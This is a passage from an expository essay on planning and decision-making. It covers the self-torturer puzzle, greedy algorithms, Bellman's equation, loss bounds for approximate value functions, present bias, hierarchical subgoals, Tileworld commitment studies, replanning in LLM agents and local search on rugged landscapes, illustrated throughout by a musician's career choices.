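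Budolfson then asks why it should be reasonable to prefer the next setting even at a point the agent knows to be the best. One possible answer is that it is reasonable to prefer an option that is significantly better in one respect and not significantly worse in any other. The next setting qualifies because the extra money is significant and the extra pain isn't. But every step up to 1,000 would also be reasonable under this rule, so Andreou would have to rely on her categories to explain why the agent should stop. The rule also seems to conflict with another principle she accepts, that people should not choose an option they know to be worse for them when a better one is available. Budolfson notes that Andreou argues in her book that there is no real conflict.

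Budolfson's other objection is practical. A man at 0 can try every setting, but he can't know what it is like to live with years of pain and an unfamiliar fortune, so he can't tell in advance which settings will be great for him. Budolfson suggests that he keep moving up until he can tell that he has passed the best point, and then stop. On Andreou's account, he may stop as soon as he reaches the first great setting. Budolfson objects that he would then be stopping while things were still improving, and before he could know that his setting was great.

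Budolfson compares his advice to a game in which someone secretly draws a number between 1 and 1,000. The player gets $10,000 on each day before that number comes up and loses $100 if he stays in too long. He should clearly go on until his first loss, because he loses only $100 and learns at once that he has gone too far. The self-torturer may find out much later, and he can't go back. In the example above, a man who realises only at 450 that he has passed the best point keeps 75% of the value he could have had, and one who realises at 600 keeps none. Marta couldn't tell that she had stayed too long at the opera house until she was 37.

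Andreou's 2025 revision of the encyclopedia entry does not discuss Budolfson's criticism. She could reply that her standard concerns which outcomes are acceptable, and that she can add a separate requirement to have good evidence before stopping. That would answer his practical objection, but he could still raise his first one, that her categories only divide up a ranking that decision theory already provides.

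### What the puzzle proves

If all its premises hold, the puzzle shows that reasonable preferences can form a cycle, so that no utility function can represent them. It also shows that someone who takes the option she reasonably prefers each time can reach an outcome she doesn't want overall, without being ignorant, weak-willed or inconsistent from one day to the next. So rationality can't consist only in taking the option one reasonably prefers each time. The puzzle doesn't show that she needs a plan, because White, Andreou, and Tenenbaum and Raffman each explain, without assuming that she made one, why she should stop.

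The premise most open to doubt is that a difference the self-torturer can't notice gives him no reason to refuse the money. If setting 0 felt exactly like 1, 1 exactly like 2, and so on, then 0 would feel exactly like 1,000. It doesn't, so some neighbouring settings must feel different even though he can't notice the difference when he compares them. Enough of these differences add up to a life of pain, so it is hard to see how none of them could give him a reason to refuse. If they give him even a weak reason, decision theorists are probably right that some step is a mistake.

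He still may not be able to find that step, but he doesn't need to. In the numerical example, if he sets a limit anywhere between 250 and 350 and keeps to it, he gets at least 97% of the best possible value.

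## Mathematical results on when local steps suffice

Suppose a cashier has coins worth 1, 3 and 4 and has to pay out 6 with as few coins as possible. If she always takes the largest coin that fits, she uses three coins, a 4 and two 1s, when two 3s would have been enough. Her first coin brought her closer to 6 than any other could have, but it left her with 2 to pay, which requires two 1s.

Computer scientists call a rule greedy if it takes whatever looks best at the present step. Kozen and Zaks (1991), in *Optimal Bounds for the Change-Making Problem*, give these coins as an example where the greedy rule fails, and point out that it never fails with American coins. A small change to the American coins would make it fail. *The Change-Making Problem* (2023) describes a United States that has replaced its 10 and 25 cent coins with 15 and 20 cent coins. A greedy cashier there would pay 30 cents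 with a 20 and two 5s instead of two 15s.

The loss can also be much larger than one coin. With coins of 1, 100 and 101, the greedy way to pay 200 is one 101 and ninety-nine 1s, although two 100s are enough.

People can check in advance whether the greedy rule always works for a given set of coins. Kozen and Zaks prove that if the rule fails for any amount, the smallest such amount is less than the sum of the two largest coins and more than one unit above the third-smallest coin. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, that amount must lie between 5 and 7, so it is enough to check 6. But they also show that a related question is hard. If the coins can have very large values, no known method always decides quickly whether the greedy rule gives the best way to pay one particular amount. So even when each step is simple, it can be difficult to know whether the steps add up to a good result.

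### Bellman's equation

The cashier can go on choosing one coin at a time and still get the best result, as long as she takes into account what each coin leaves her to pay. Let *V*(*n*) be the smallest number of coins that make up *n*. Then *V*(0) = 0, and for every larger amount

$$V(n) = 1 + \min_{c \le n} V(n-c)$$

where *c* is the coin she takes first. Working upwards from 1, she finds that the amounts from 1 to 5 need 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2 coins. To pay 6, she can start with a 4, which takes 1 + *V*(2) = 3 coins in all, with a 3, which takes 1 + *V*(3) = 2, or with a 1, which takes 1 + *V*(5) = 3. She starts with a 3.

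*V* is a value function, a rule that scores each situation by how well things can go from there on. The mathematician Richard Bellman gave the general equation for such functions in the 1950s. Dietterich (2008), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, writes it as

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s' \mid s,a) + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr]$$

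Here *s* is the agent's present situation and *a* is an action open to her. *P* is the probability that the action takes her to situation *s*′, and *R* is the pay-off she gets from that step. The discount factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1 and makes later pay-offs count for less. *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total discounted pay-off she can expect from *s* onwards.

The equation holds because, after its first step, the best course of action must continue with the best course from the new situation. Otherwise she could swap in a better continuation and improve the whole. So the value of the best course is the pay-off of its first step plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. Any action that gives the maximum in the equation is therefore the first step of some best course. She can choose it without working out the rest, then do the same in the next situation.

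Suppose Marta's discount factor is 0.9. The cruise contract is worth 8 to her this year and leaves her in a position worth 30, while the opera house is worth 4 this year and leaves her in a position worth 40. The cruise scores 8 + 0.9 × 30 = 35 and the opera house 4 + 0.9 × 40 = 40, so she takes the opera house. Simon had suggested scoring a step on both its immediate value and the position it leaves the agent in. Bellman's equation specifies how the position must be scored for a series of good steps to be good overall.

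Bellman's equation applies to the self-torturer only if decision theorists are right that his preferences don't really form a cycle, because if they did, he would have no value function. If the theorists are right, every setting up to 300 in the numerical example has the same value, 150, since he can still go on to 300 from there.

A correct value function is usually as hard to find as a full plan. The cashier needed only a few sums, but the standard methods generally have to work through every situation that could arise. Dietterich notes that this takes too much computation for most problems in artificial intelligence. Simon's agent therefore has to guess how good a position is.

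### The cost of guessing wrong

How much can an agent lose by guessing? Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, consider an agent whose score for every situation is within *ε* of the true value. She looks one step ahead and takes whichever action looks best by her own scores. They prove that her total falls short of the best possible total by at most

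$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

In any single choice, she may overrate the action she takes by up to *γε* and underrate the best action by up to the same amount, so she loses at most 2*γε* by choosing wrongly. She can lose this much again at every later step, and the discounted sum of these maximum losses is the formula above.

With *γ* = 0.9 and *ε* = 1, she can lose up to 1.8/0.1 = 18 compared with the best possible result. This guarantee is useful if she can earn up to 10 at each step, because her whole future is then worth up to 100. If she can earn at most 1 at each step, the guarantee is worthless, because her whole future is worth at most 10.

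Marta can lose close to the limit just by repeating the same mistake. Suppose each further year at the opera house leaves her 1.7 worse off than leaving would, and she could leave in any spring without further loss. She overrates her position at the opera house by 1 and underrates the assistant conductor's post by 1. Measured against the best she could do, staying seems to score −1.7 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.8 and leaving seems to score 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. So she stays, and every spring she carefully makes the same comparison and stays again. After fifteen years she has lost about 13.5, and if she never left she would lose 17.

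She can reduce the loss by looking further ahead. An agent with a horizon of *H* steps goes through every sequence of *H* steps, adds up the pay-offs along the way, and uses her guess only for the situation at the end. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this is equivalent to looking one step ahead with better scores, because each extra step of lookahead shrinks the largest error by a factor of *γ*. Combined with Singh and Yee's result, this means she loses at most

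$$\frac{2\gamma^{H}\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With *γ* = 0.9, *ε* = 1 and a horizon of ten steps, that is 2 × 0.349/0.1, or about 7. With twenty steps it is about 2.4.

However, the number of sequences usually grows exponentially with the horizon. If she has three options at each step, she has 59,049 ten-step sequences to compare. Game-playing programs therefore combine rough scores with a selective search. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, gets its rough scores from a neural network and corrects for their errors by searching ahead along promising lines.

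Unlike a chess player, someone planning a career also doesn't know exactly what each move will do. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the one-step result to an agent whose model of the world is also wrong. Part of the added loss depends on the gap between the best and worst possible futures. Suppose that gap is 100, and that for each step she misjudges the pay-off by up to 0.05 and moves up to 2.5 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The most she can lose by looking one step ahead then rises from 18 to 64. Looking further ahead is a less reliable remedy because she makes new errors about each step she considers. In *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025), the limit on the loss includes a term for these errors that grows with the horizon.

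Singh and Yee mention two other limitations. The first is that nobody can calculate *ε* without knowing the true values. A partial substitute is to compare the agent's score for each situation with the score she would give it after looking one step ahead. If the two never differ by more than *δ*, then *ε* is at most *δ*/(1 − *γ*). With *γ* = 0.9, she would have to keep these differences down to 0.1 to be sure her scores were within 1 of the true values.

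The second is that an agent can have a small loss without getting near her goal. Suppose she cares only about a goal worth 100, which she could reach in twenty years. At a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth 100 × 0.9²⁰, or about 12, to her today. If she never reaches it, she loses 12, which is within the limit of 18 for one-step lookahead. With a ten-step horizon she can lose at most 7, so she must eventually reach the goal, though she might reach it up to eight years late.

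These are worst cases. Rough scores often work much better, because an agent doesn't need accurate scores if they put the right action first. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) finds that a very crude method is optimal in many of the environments researchers use to test learning programs. The agent scores each action by how well things would go on average if it acted at random afterwards, and takes the action with the highest score. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), made the environments less predictable. The crude method still achieved at least 95% of the best possible result in more than half of them, and in many others the agent needed only to improve the scores with a few steps of lookahead.

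Most of these environments are simple games in which a position that is good for a random player is also good for a skilled one. This may be true of Marta's early career, when almost any job with live players opens up further chances. It is less likely to be true later in her career. If only one narrow series of posts leads to a major orchestra, someone choosing jobs at random would almost never get there from any starting point, so every first step would look about equally bad.

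### What subgoals save

An agent can also avoid a long search by dividing the route into stages. Suppose Marta is twelve steps from a conducting career, with three options at each step. She has 3¹² = 531,441 paths to compare. If she can divide the steps into four independent stages of three, she has only 3³ = 27 paths to compare in each stage, or 108 in all, which is nearly 5,000 times fewer.

She can rely on this shortcut only if the best paths for the separate stages also make up the best path overall, which requires that:

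- At least one of the best complete paths passes through all her subgoals. If the best way to become a conductor skips the conservatoire, she will miss it by making a conservatoire degree her first subgoal.
- However she reaches a subgoal, she ends up in the same situation. If one way of getting the degree leaves her in debt and another doesn't, her choice in the first stage affects her options in the second.
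- The value of the whole path is the sum of the values of its stages.

The second condition is often false, but the method still works if each stage can end in only a few different ways. Suppose each of the first three stages can leave her either in debt or not. She has 27 paths to examine in the first stage and 27 from each of two starting points in each of the other three, which makes 27 + 3 × 54 = 189. If she keeps the best path to each ending, she can put the stages together correctly. The method no longer reduces the number of paths to examine if every path leads to a different situation, because then she can't discard any of them.

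### What subgoals cost

Dietterich's article is about programs that learn by trial and error to do tasks a programmer has divided into subtasks. He uses a robot in a room with two doors to show how this division can go wrong. The robot has to reach a goal in the next room in as few moves as possible. The programmer divides the task into leaving the first room and then getting to the goal. The upper door is two moves from the goal, and the lower door is six.

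Suppose the robot is one move from the lower door and three from the upper one. If it performs the first subtask as well as possible, it leaves by the lower door and reaches the goal in 1 + 6 = 7 moves. Going through the upper door would have taken 3 + 2 = 5 moves. The robot solved both subtasks perfectly, so the fault lies in how the programmer described the first one.

Dietterich calls a policy recursively optimal if the agent performs each subtask as well as possible, given how it performs that subtask's own smaller subtasks. A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that keeps to the same division into subtasks gets a better total result. Leaving a room by the nearest door is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal when another door would make the whole route shorter. Even a hierarchically optimal policy may not be the best overall, because the division into subtasks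 can rule out the best route.

Dietterich nevertheless designs his method to find recursively optimal policies, because the robot can then learn each subtask independently of its purpose and use what it has learnt about leaving rooms on the way to any goal. To be hierarchically optimal, it would have to learn a different way of leaving the room for each destination. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) concludes that both kinds of optimality are useful, to degrees that vary from case to case.

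The programmer can fix the robot's problem by scoring the doors. If the robot gets −2 for leaving by the upper door and −6 for the lower one, its total is −5 by the upper door and −7 by the lower one, so it correctly chooses the upper door. These scores are the true values of the two positions, so the programmer has supplied a small part of the value function. Someone who doesn't know the scores can start with guesses, solve the whole problem, and use the result to correct the guesses. Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin proved that repeating this process eventually produces a hierarchically optimal policy, but Dietterich notes that it isn't always faster than solving the original problem without subtasks. The problem doesn't arise if a subtask can end in only one way.

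A badly chosen subgoal can even stop the robot from reaching the goal. Suppose it can also move back into the first room, and the programmer ends the second subtask when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the second room. From most places in that room, a door is nearer than the goal. The robot therefore goes back through the door, starts the first subtask again, and repeats this cycle for ever.

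Marta's strategy has the same weakness as the first version of the robot's instructions. If her subgoal is any paid job in which she works with conductors, she may take the opera house job because she can get it sooner, even though the assistant conductor's post would leave her much closer to conducting. She can avoid this mistake by comparing her chances of conducting after each job she could get, without planning those later years in detail. Researchers can study by experiment how people choose their subgoals, but this part of the calculation is the same for anyone who works in stages.

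### Overweighting present costs

An agent can also go wrong when she knows every cost exactly. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, study an agent with present bias, who gives extra weight to immediate costs. They begin with a story by the economist George Akerlof about a parcel he had to send. Every day he had something more pressing to do and resolved to send it the next day. This went on for months, until a friend offered to include the parcel in a larger shipment.

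In their model, a task is a network of situations with a cost for moving from each to the next. The agent chooses the route to the goal with the lowest total cost, after multiplying the cost of the first step by a factor *b* greater than 1. She takes that step, then recalculates her route the same way. She is naive because she assumes she will follow the rest of her current plan.

Suppose a task costs a person 10 whenever she does it, each day of delay costs 1 more, and she multiplies today's costs by 1.5 when deciding. Doing the task today seems to cost 1.5 × 10 = 15. Waiting until tomorrow seems to cost 1.5 × 1 + 10 = 11.5, so she waits. The next day she faces the same choice and waits again. If a deadline forces her to act after twenty days, the total cost is 20 for the delay plus 10 for the task, or 30, instead of the 10 it would have been on the first day.

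In general, if the task costs *c* and a day's delay costs *x*, she puts the task off whenever (*b* − 1)*c* is greater than *bx*. Here the values are 5 and 1.5, so she is far from the point at which she would act. A weight of just over 1.11 would have produced the whole delay.

This differs from using a discount factor. Someone who discounts every day at the same rate ranks two dates the same way in advance as when the first one arrives, so she has no reason to change her plan. On Monday, the present-biased agent would rather do the task on Tuesday than on Wednesday, but on Tuesday she prefers Wednesday and changes her plan. Economists combine the two kinds of weighting in a model called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017) credits to David Laibson.

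Much of the damage comes from the agent's naivety. Suppose she has the same bias but is sophisticated. She will accept a delay of up to four days, which seems to cost her 1.5 + 3 + 10 = 14.5, but not five, which seems to cost 15.5. Working backwards from a deadline on day 20, she sees that if she doesn't act now, she will next act on day 5. Five days is too long for her, so she does the task at once. With a different deadline, she might wait up to four days.

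### Exponential losses

The delay in this example tripled the cost of the task, but Kleinberg and Oren show that present bias can raise the cost far more. Suppose waiting is free, but the cost of the task starts at 1 and rises by 40% a day. Doing the task today seems to cost 1.5 and doing it tomorrow seems to cost 1.4, so the agent waits. Both figures grow at the same rate, so she makes the same choice every day. After twenty days the task costs 1.4²⁰, or about 837. More generally, if the cost grows at each step by any factor *μ* smaller than *b*, then after *n* steps she faces a cost of *μⁿ* for a task she could have done for 1.

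They then ask which tasks can produce losses like this. Their answer uses a pattern called a fan, a chain of situations that are also all linked to one common point. Akerlof's parcel has this structure because each day leads to the next and he could have sent the parcel on any of them. Kleinberg and Oren prove that a large network that makes an agent's costs exponentially larger than necessary must contain a fan whose size is at least a fixed fraction of the whole. The fan may be visible only after one merges some neighbouring situations and leaves out others. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (Tang, Teng and colleagues, 2014) later confirmed Kleinberg and Oren's conjecture that Akerlof's structure is the worst case.

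The proof depends on how fast the cost of finishing can grow. However badly the agent chooses, a single step can multiply the cost of the cheapest remaining route by at most *b*. For that cost to become enormous, she must pass through a long series of situations in which finishing costs more and more. From each of these, a cheapest way to finish avoids the rest of the path she takes. The path and these unused routes together form the fan.

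The task with a constant cost of 10 also has a fan, but its loss grew by only 1 a day, so a fan doesn't guarantee an exponential loss. The result narrows the search for exponential losses to long tasks that people could finish at any time but that get harder the longer they wait. *Present-Biased Optimization* (2020) reports that other researchers have since studied agents whose bias varies at random from step to step, and found conditions under which the worst loss is still exponential and others under which it stays within a constant factor.

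Marta's springs at the opera house look like a fan, because each year leads to the next and she could leave in any of them. Leaving gets harder as people come to think of her as a pianist. If the difficulty grows by 10% a year, leaving is more than four times as hard after fifteen years. A bias of 1.5 would be more than enough to make her plan every spring to leave the following year.

The same model explains why a deadline can help. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student on a three-week course who has to complete two projects and gets a reward of 16 at the end. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Future effort and rewards count half as much for her as present ones.

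In the first week, she plans to rest and then do one project in each of the other two weeks. In the second week, doing one project now and one later seems to take 4 + 4/2 = 6 units of effort, while leaving both to the last week seems to take 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, so she puts them off. In the last week, both projects would take 9 units of effort for a reward that seems worth 8, so she drops the course. If the teacher requires one project by the end of the second week, she does one then and one in the last week, and finishes the course. In unweighted terms, she puts in 9 units of effort for a reward of 16, instead of putting in 2 over the first two weeks and getting nothing.

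The deadline only removed an option. Kleinberg and Oren point out that removing an option can never help someone whose preferences stay consistent over time. The deadline helps the student because she would have used the option to undermine her own plan. A rule that Marta must apply for three conducting posts every year works the same way, provided she can make herself keep it.

### Open-ended goals and unknown options

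These results all assume a complete description of the problem. Singh and Yee assume finite sets of situations and actions, with known rewards and probabilities. Kleinberg and Oren's agent knows every route to a fixed endpoint and how much effort each step will take.

An open-ended goal doesn't determine the true value of each position. Marta hasn't decided whether conducting a good amateur orchestra at 45 would count as success. Staying near her father is a strong position if it would and a weak one if it wouldn't. Each answer gives her a different value function, so until she decides, her scores have no true values to approximate, and *ε* and the limit on her loss have no meaning. She can still choose a step that is best on every reasonable reading of her goal, if one exists.

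Subgoals also become less useful, because the agent may have to reopen stages she thought were finished. A novelist who divides her book into chapters may discover in chapter ten what the book is about and have to rewrite chapter one. Kleinberg and Oren's measure of loss also requires a definite endpoint and a route to it that takes the least total effort. In their model, someone without a present bias takes that route and never delays without reason. But Tenenbaum's baker, who has an indeterminate end and may have no bias at all, can still spend the whole afternoon by the radio.

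An agent can replace the open-ended goal with a definite one, such as conducting a paid orchestra by age 40. However, her steps can be optimal for the substitute and still lead to an outcome she does not want overall, a drawback Simon found in measurable subgoals.

Unknown options cause a different problem. Bellman's equation takes the best action from a list, and the agent can only list actions she has thought of. Marta's list didn't include the choir rehearsal. Leaving out such chances makes her score every position too low, and the error is larger for an opera house than for a cruise ship because more of these chances would arise there. It is probably sensible for her to raise the scores of positions where she expects to meet many musicians, but she has no way of knowing by how much.

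Looking further ahead doesn't solve this. Each extra step shrinks the error in her scores only if she considers every option open to her at that step. If she looks ten years ahead but considers only the options she knows about, she gets an accurate value for a career in which nothing unexpected happens.

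## Simulations of commitment, replanning and local search

An agent that can't list its options in advance has to decide how long to keep a strategy, how often to rethink it and how much effort to put into looking for new opportunities. Simulations let researchers study these decisions one at a time. For example, a researcher can run a simulated agent thousands of times and change only how readily it reconsiders its plans, which is impossible with a person's life. But the researcher also designs the simulated world, and a policy that works well in one world may work badly in another.

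### The Tileworld

Martha Pollack, who helped design the 1988 architecture with a filter and an override, later helped build a world for testing such agents. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot on a grid that earns points by moving tiles into holes while avoiding obstacles. Objects appear and disappear while it works, so a hole may vanish as the robot approaches it, or a more valuable one may open nearby. The researcher sets how fast the world changes and how much the holes differ in value and difficulty.

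Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare degrees of commitment. Their bold agent finished its current plan before making another, while their cautious agent reconsidered its plan at every opportunity. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured each agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

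Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time and making a plan takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units. The cautious agent plans before every step and arrives after 30. But if the hole vanishes after three steps, the bold agent still walks the remaining seven, while the cautious agent changes course at once.

In Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, the bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because most plans stayed good and the cautious agent wasted time checking its own. The cautious agent did better when the world changed fast and planning took little time.

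In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the robot also needed fuel and got extra points for matching the shape of a tile to its hole. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 time units for each combination. The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates. Its advantage first grew and then shrank as the world sped up.

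Pollack explains this by two problems that both get worse as the world changes faster. More options appear, so an agent that considers them all spends more time thinking and less time acting. But an agent also completes fewer of its tasks, so each good opportunity it ignores matters more. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at nearly everything.

Commitment therefore helped at every speed in Pollack's world but not in Kinny and Georgeff's. The agents' designs probably explain part of the difference. Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agent kept reconsidering even when nothing had happened, whereas Pollack's least committed agent stopped to think only when it perceived a change, so it lost little in a slow world by being so open to new options. Pollack's filter also had an override, so even her most committed agent could sometimes reconsider. "Commitment" meant something slightly different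 in the two experiments, and neither result shows how committed agents should be in general.

Both experiments fixed the agent's policy before it started. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent decide before each step whether to carry on with its plan or stop to deliberate. It deliberates only if the expected improvement is worth more than the time it would take. Suppose deliberating takes time worth 3 units of utility and has a 10% chance of finding a plan worth 20 units more. The expected gain is 2, so the agent should carry on. If the world becomes less stable and the chance rises to 20%, the expected gain is 4 and the agent should deliberate.

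In the Tileworld, this agent outperformed agents with fixed policies. However, Schut and Wooldridge gave it accurate information about how often the world changed, and assumed that this rate would stay the same. Marta has no such figures for the music business. She can at least adjust as she goes, for example by reviewing her plans less often if her last few reviews changed nothing.

### How often to replan

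A simple calculation shows why the best policy often lies between the extremes. Suppose an agent makes a new plan every *k* steps, at a cost of *c*. A new plan fits the world perfectly, but with each step it gets more out of date, which adds *d* to the cost of every later step. The average cost per step is

$$\frac{c}{k} + \frac{d(k-1)}{2}$$

With *c* = 8 and *d* = 1, the agent loses 8 per step if it replans at every step, 3.5 if it replans every four steps, and 8 if it replans every sixteen. The best interval is about $\sqrt{2c/d}$, or four steps. If plans go out of date four times as fast, the best interval falls to two steps.

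Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, found a similar pattern in agents built on large language models. They tested the agents in a network of points, where the agent searches but can see only the part around it, and in Crafter, a game based on Minecraft in which the player has to survive, gather materials and make tools. The researchers had a model with 70 billion parameters write a plan at every step, every two steps, every four steps and so on, or never, and ran each version 100 times in each world. In both worlds, the agents did best when they planned at an intermediate frequency.

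The decline at high replanning frequencies is surprising because thinking takes no game time in either world. In the Tileworld, by contrast, a hole may disappear if the agent thinks for too long. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that frequent replanning makes the agent's behaviour unstable. In the network search, the agent that planned at every step retraced its route more than any other agent.

Like Schut and Wooldridge, Paglieri and colleagues weigh the expected gain from planning against its cost. They count the computation and the time that planning takes, and add a cost for instability:

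$$C_{\text{noise}} = k_{\text{noise}} \, f \, (1 - Q)$$

Here *f* is how often the agent plans, *Q* is the average quality of its plans and *k*<sub>noise</sub> is a constant. If its plans were perfect, *Q* would be 1 and frequent replanning would do no harm of this kind. The researchers didn't measure this harm directly, and they mention other possible causes of the decline, such as long records that distract the model from relevant information. The decline also appeared with another language model and in a text-based game, although the best planning frequency varied.

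Models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan either always or never, so the researchers trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, in two stages. It first learnt from 1,024 recorded games of Crafter in which the larger model had planned every two to twelve steps. It then played the game itself and received rewards for progress, minus a penalty for the length of its plans. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy on the same games with the plans removed. The copy trained with plans learnt faster and made more progress.

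A model that skipped the first stage did worse when encouraged to plan than when it wasn't. Planning seems to have helped only after the model had seen examples of it. When the researchers raised the penalty for planning, the fully trained model planned less without playing much worse, perhaps because it had internalized some of the planning it used to write down.

The trained model slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter one, by 0.387 to 0.379, and produced 85% less text. This gap mostly reflects training rather than planning, because the larger model had no practice at the game. The difference between the two small models is better evidence about planning. None of the trained agents finished Crafter on their own, but the planning agent did when a person wrote its plans, such as to fight a skeleton and then collect some iron ore, and left the individual moves to the agent.

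These results come from a few games and fairly small models, and Paglieri and colleagues leave open how the best replanning frequency changes with larger models. A model that makes better and more consistent plans might be able to replan more often without switching back and forth between plans.

### Local search on a rugged landscape

Agents can also get stuck because they consider only small changes. The management scholar Daniel Levinthal studied this problem in 1997 with a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which a firm makes *N* choices, each with two options. Each choice's contribution to performance depends on *K* of the other choices. The computer draws these contributions at random, and the firm's performance is their average.

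The possible combinations form a landscape in which better combinations are higher. In local search, the firm considers changing one choice at a time and makes the change only if it improves performance. It stops at a peak, a combination that no single change can improve. If *K* is zero, the firm can improve each choice separately and the landscape has only one peak. As *K* grows, the landscape becomes rugged, with many peaks of different heights.

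An airline with three choices illustrates this. The figures are invented, but the choices depend on each other in a familiar way, since meals are worth more on long flights.

| Routes | Meals | Airports | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | No | Outlying | 60 |
| Short | No | Main | 55 |
| Short | Yes | Outlying | 45 |
| Short | Yes | Main | 50 |
| Long | No | Outlying | 40 |
| Long | No | Main | 65 |
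| Long | Yes | Outlying | 55 |
| Long | Yes | Main | 90 |

Suppose the airline flies short routes from outlying airports and serves no meals, and its performance is 60. Adding meals would lower its performance to 45, moving to main airports would lower it to 55, and switching to long routes would lower it to 40. The airline compares these options accurately and changes nothing. It stays stuck on the lower of two peaks, although a different combination of choices would raise its performance to 90.

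At 37, Marta may be on a lower peak. Her job, home town and reputation as a pianist suit each other, so changing only one of them would leave her worse off.

The airline could escape by changing its routes and airports together, which would bring it 65. But twelve choices make 4,096 combinations, and a firm can't try them all.

### A coarse picture of the landscape

Levinthal and Giovanni Gavetti showed in 2000 that a firm can do much better with a simplified picture of its landscape. In their model, managers understand only some of the choices, and know how well each option for those choices does on average across all possible settings of the others. They pick the option that looks best, keep to it, and settle the remaining choices by local search.

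For example, suppose the airline's managers think only about routes. The four combinations with short routes score 52.5 on average and the four with long routes score 62.5, so the managers choose long routes. They may start at 40, with no meals and outlying airports. From there, either adding meals or moving to main airports improves performance, and doing both raises it to 90. The managers don't need to know beforehand that meals and main airports work well together.

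Gavetti and Levinthal found that even a crude picture was a powerful guide, because it brought the firm to a better part of the landscape before local search began. Such a picture works much like a medium-term strategy, and it also requires commitment. When the airline's performance is at 40, going back to short routes would raise it to 60 at once, so an airline that judged every change by its immediate result would go back.

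The picture can also mislead. If long routes worked very badly without both meals and main airports, the other three long-route combinations might score 20, 40 and 45. Long routes would then average 48.75, so the managers would choose short routes, end up with a score of 60, and miss the best combination, which would still score 90. A coarse picture is therefore useful only if good combinations tend to have fairly good neighbours.

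Gavetti and Levinthal's simulated managers also had correct averages, whereas Marta's picture of the profession comes from a few conductors she has met, most of whom succeeded.

### Distant goals and small steps

A firm can also know exactly where it wants to go and still be able to take only one small step at a time. Albert and Menon (2020), in *Myopic Search and Temporally Distant Goals*, model a firm that takes as its goal the best combination within a certain number of changes. In each period, it considers one change at random and scores both its present combination and the new one as

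$$Q = \Pi + \Pi_{\text{goal}} \, (1-m)^{d}$$

where Π is the immediate performance, Π<sub>goal</sub> is the performance at the goal, and *d* is the number of changes still needed to get there. The firm's temporal myopia *m* is how strongly it discounts the goal for each remaining step. At *m* = 0 it doesn't discount the goal at all, and at *m* = 1 it ignores a goal it hasn't reached.

Suppose the airline's performance is 60 and its goal is the combination worth 90, three changes away. It considers moving to main airports, which would lower its performance to 55 but leave it only two changes from the goal.

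| Myopia *m* | Score if it stays | Score if it moves | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 145 | Stay |
| 0.4 | 79.4 | 87.4 | Move |
| 1 | 60 | 55 | Stay |

The moderately myopic airline accepts an immediate loss to get closer to its goal, which Albert and Menon call a stepping-stone decision. After the move, it could gain 5 points by returning to outlying airports, but it refuses because this would take it further from the goal. They call this refusal a strategic reject. Marta made one when she turned down the cruise ship.

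Albert and Menon ran 1,000 simulated firms, each with twelve choices on a very rugged landscape. The firms did best with a myopia of 0.4 and a goal at most three changes away. Firms with no myopia did as badly as firms that ignored their goals.

Distant goals were better in themselves, but firms reached them less often. Among the best-performing type of firm, 61% reached their goal when it was at most three changes away, compared with 33% when it could be anywhere on the landscape. A firm that reached a nearby goal could set another from there, so it often got further through a series of modest goals than by aiming for the highest peak from the start.

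Albert and Menon then removed each kind of decision in turn. Firms that couldn't make strategic rejects performed only slightly worse, but took 52 periods to settle instead of 27. They kept climbing mediocre peaks and coming down again, making an average of 4.7 stepping-stone decisions instead of 1.6. Firms that couldn't make stepping-stone decisions did no better than firms without goals. So on a rugged landscape, an agent that never accepts a temporary loss gains little from a long-term goal.

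The finding that patience does harm is less convincing, because it depends on how the model scores a goal. At *m* = 0, the firm gives the goal its full value however far away it is, so it gains nothing by getting closer and has no reason to accept a loss on the way. A patient firm that used Bellman's equation would also count what it earned in each later period, so it would move now to get more periods at 90. The simulation therefore shows that an agent needs some reason to make progress today, which discounting provides in this model, but not that caring less about the future is generally useful.

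The best distance for a goal also depends on how much the choices affect each other. When choices were moderately interdependent, firms did best if they were less myopic and had goals up to five changes away. When the choices hardly affected each other, even firms that ignored their goals reached 97% of the best possible performance. Someone whose career decisions are mostly independent could therefore do well by improving one thing at a time, but Marta probably couldn't.

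All these firms knew the exact value of their goal. With twelve choices, 298 other combinations are within three changes of a firm's current one, and the simulation identified the best of them for each firm. A real firm would have to guess, and might accept several losses on the way to a combination that turned out to be mediocre.

### Noticing an opportunity

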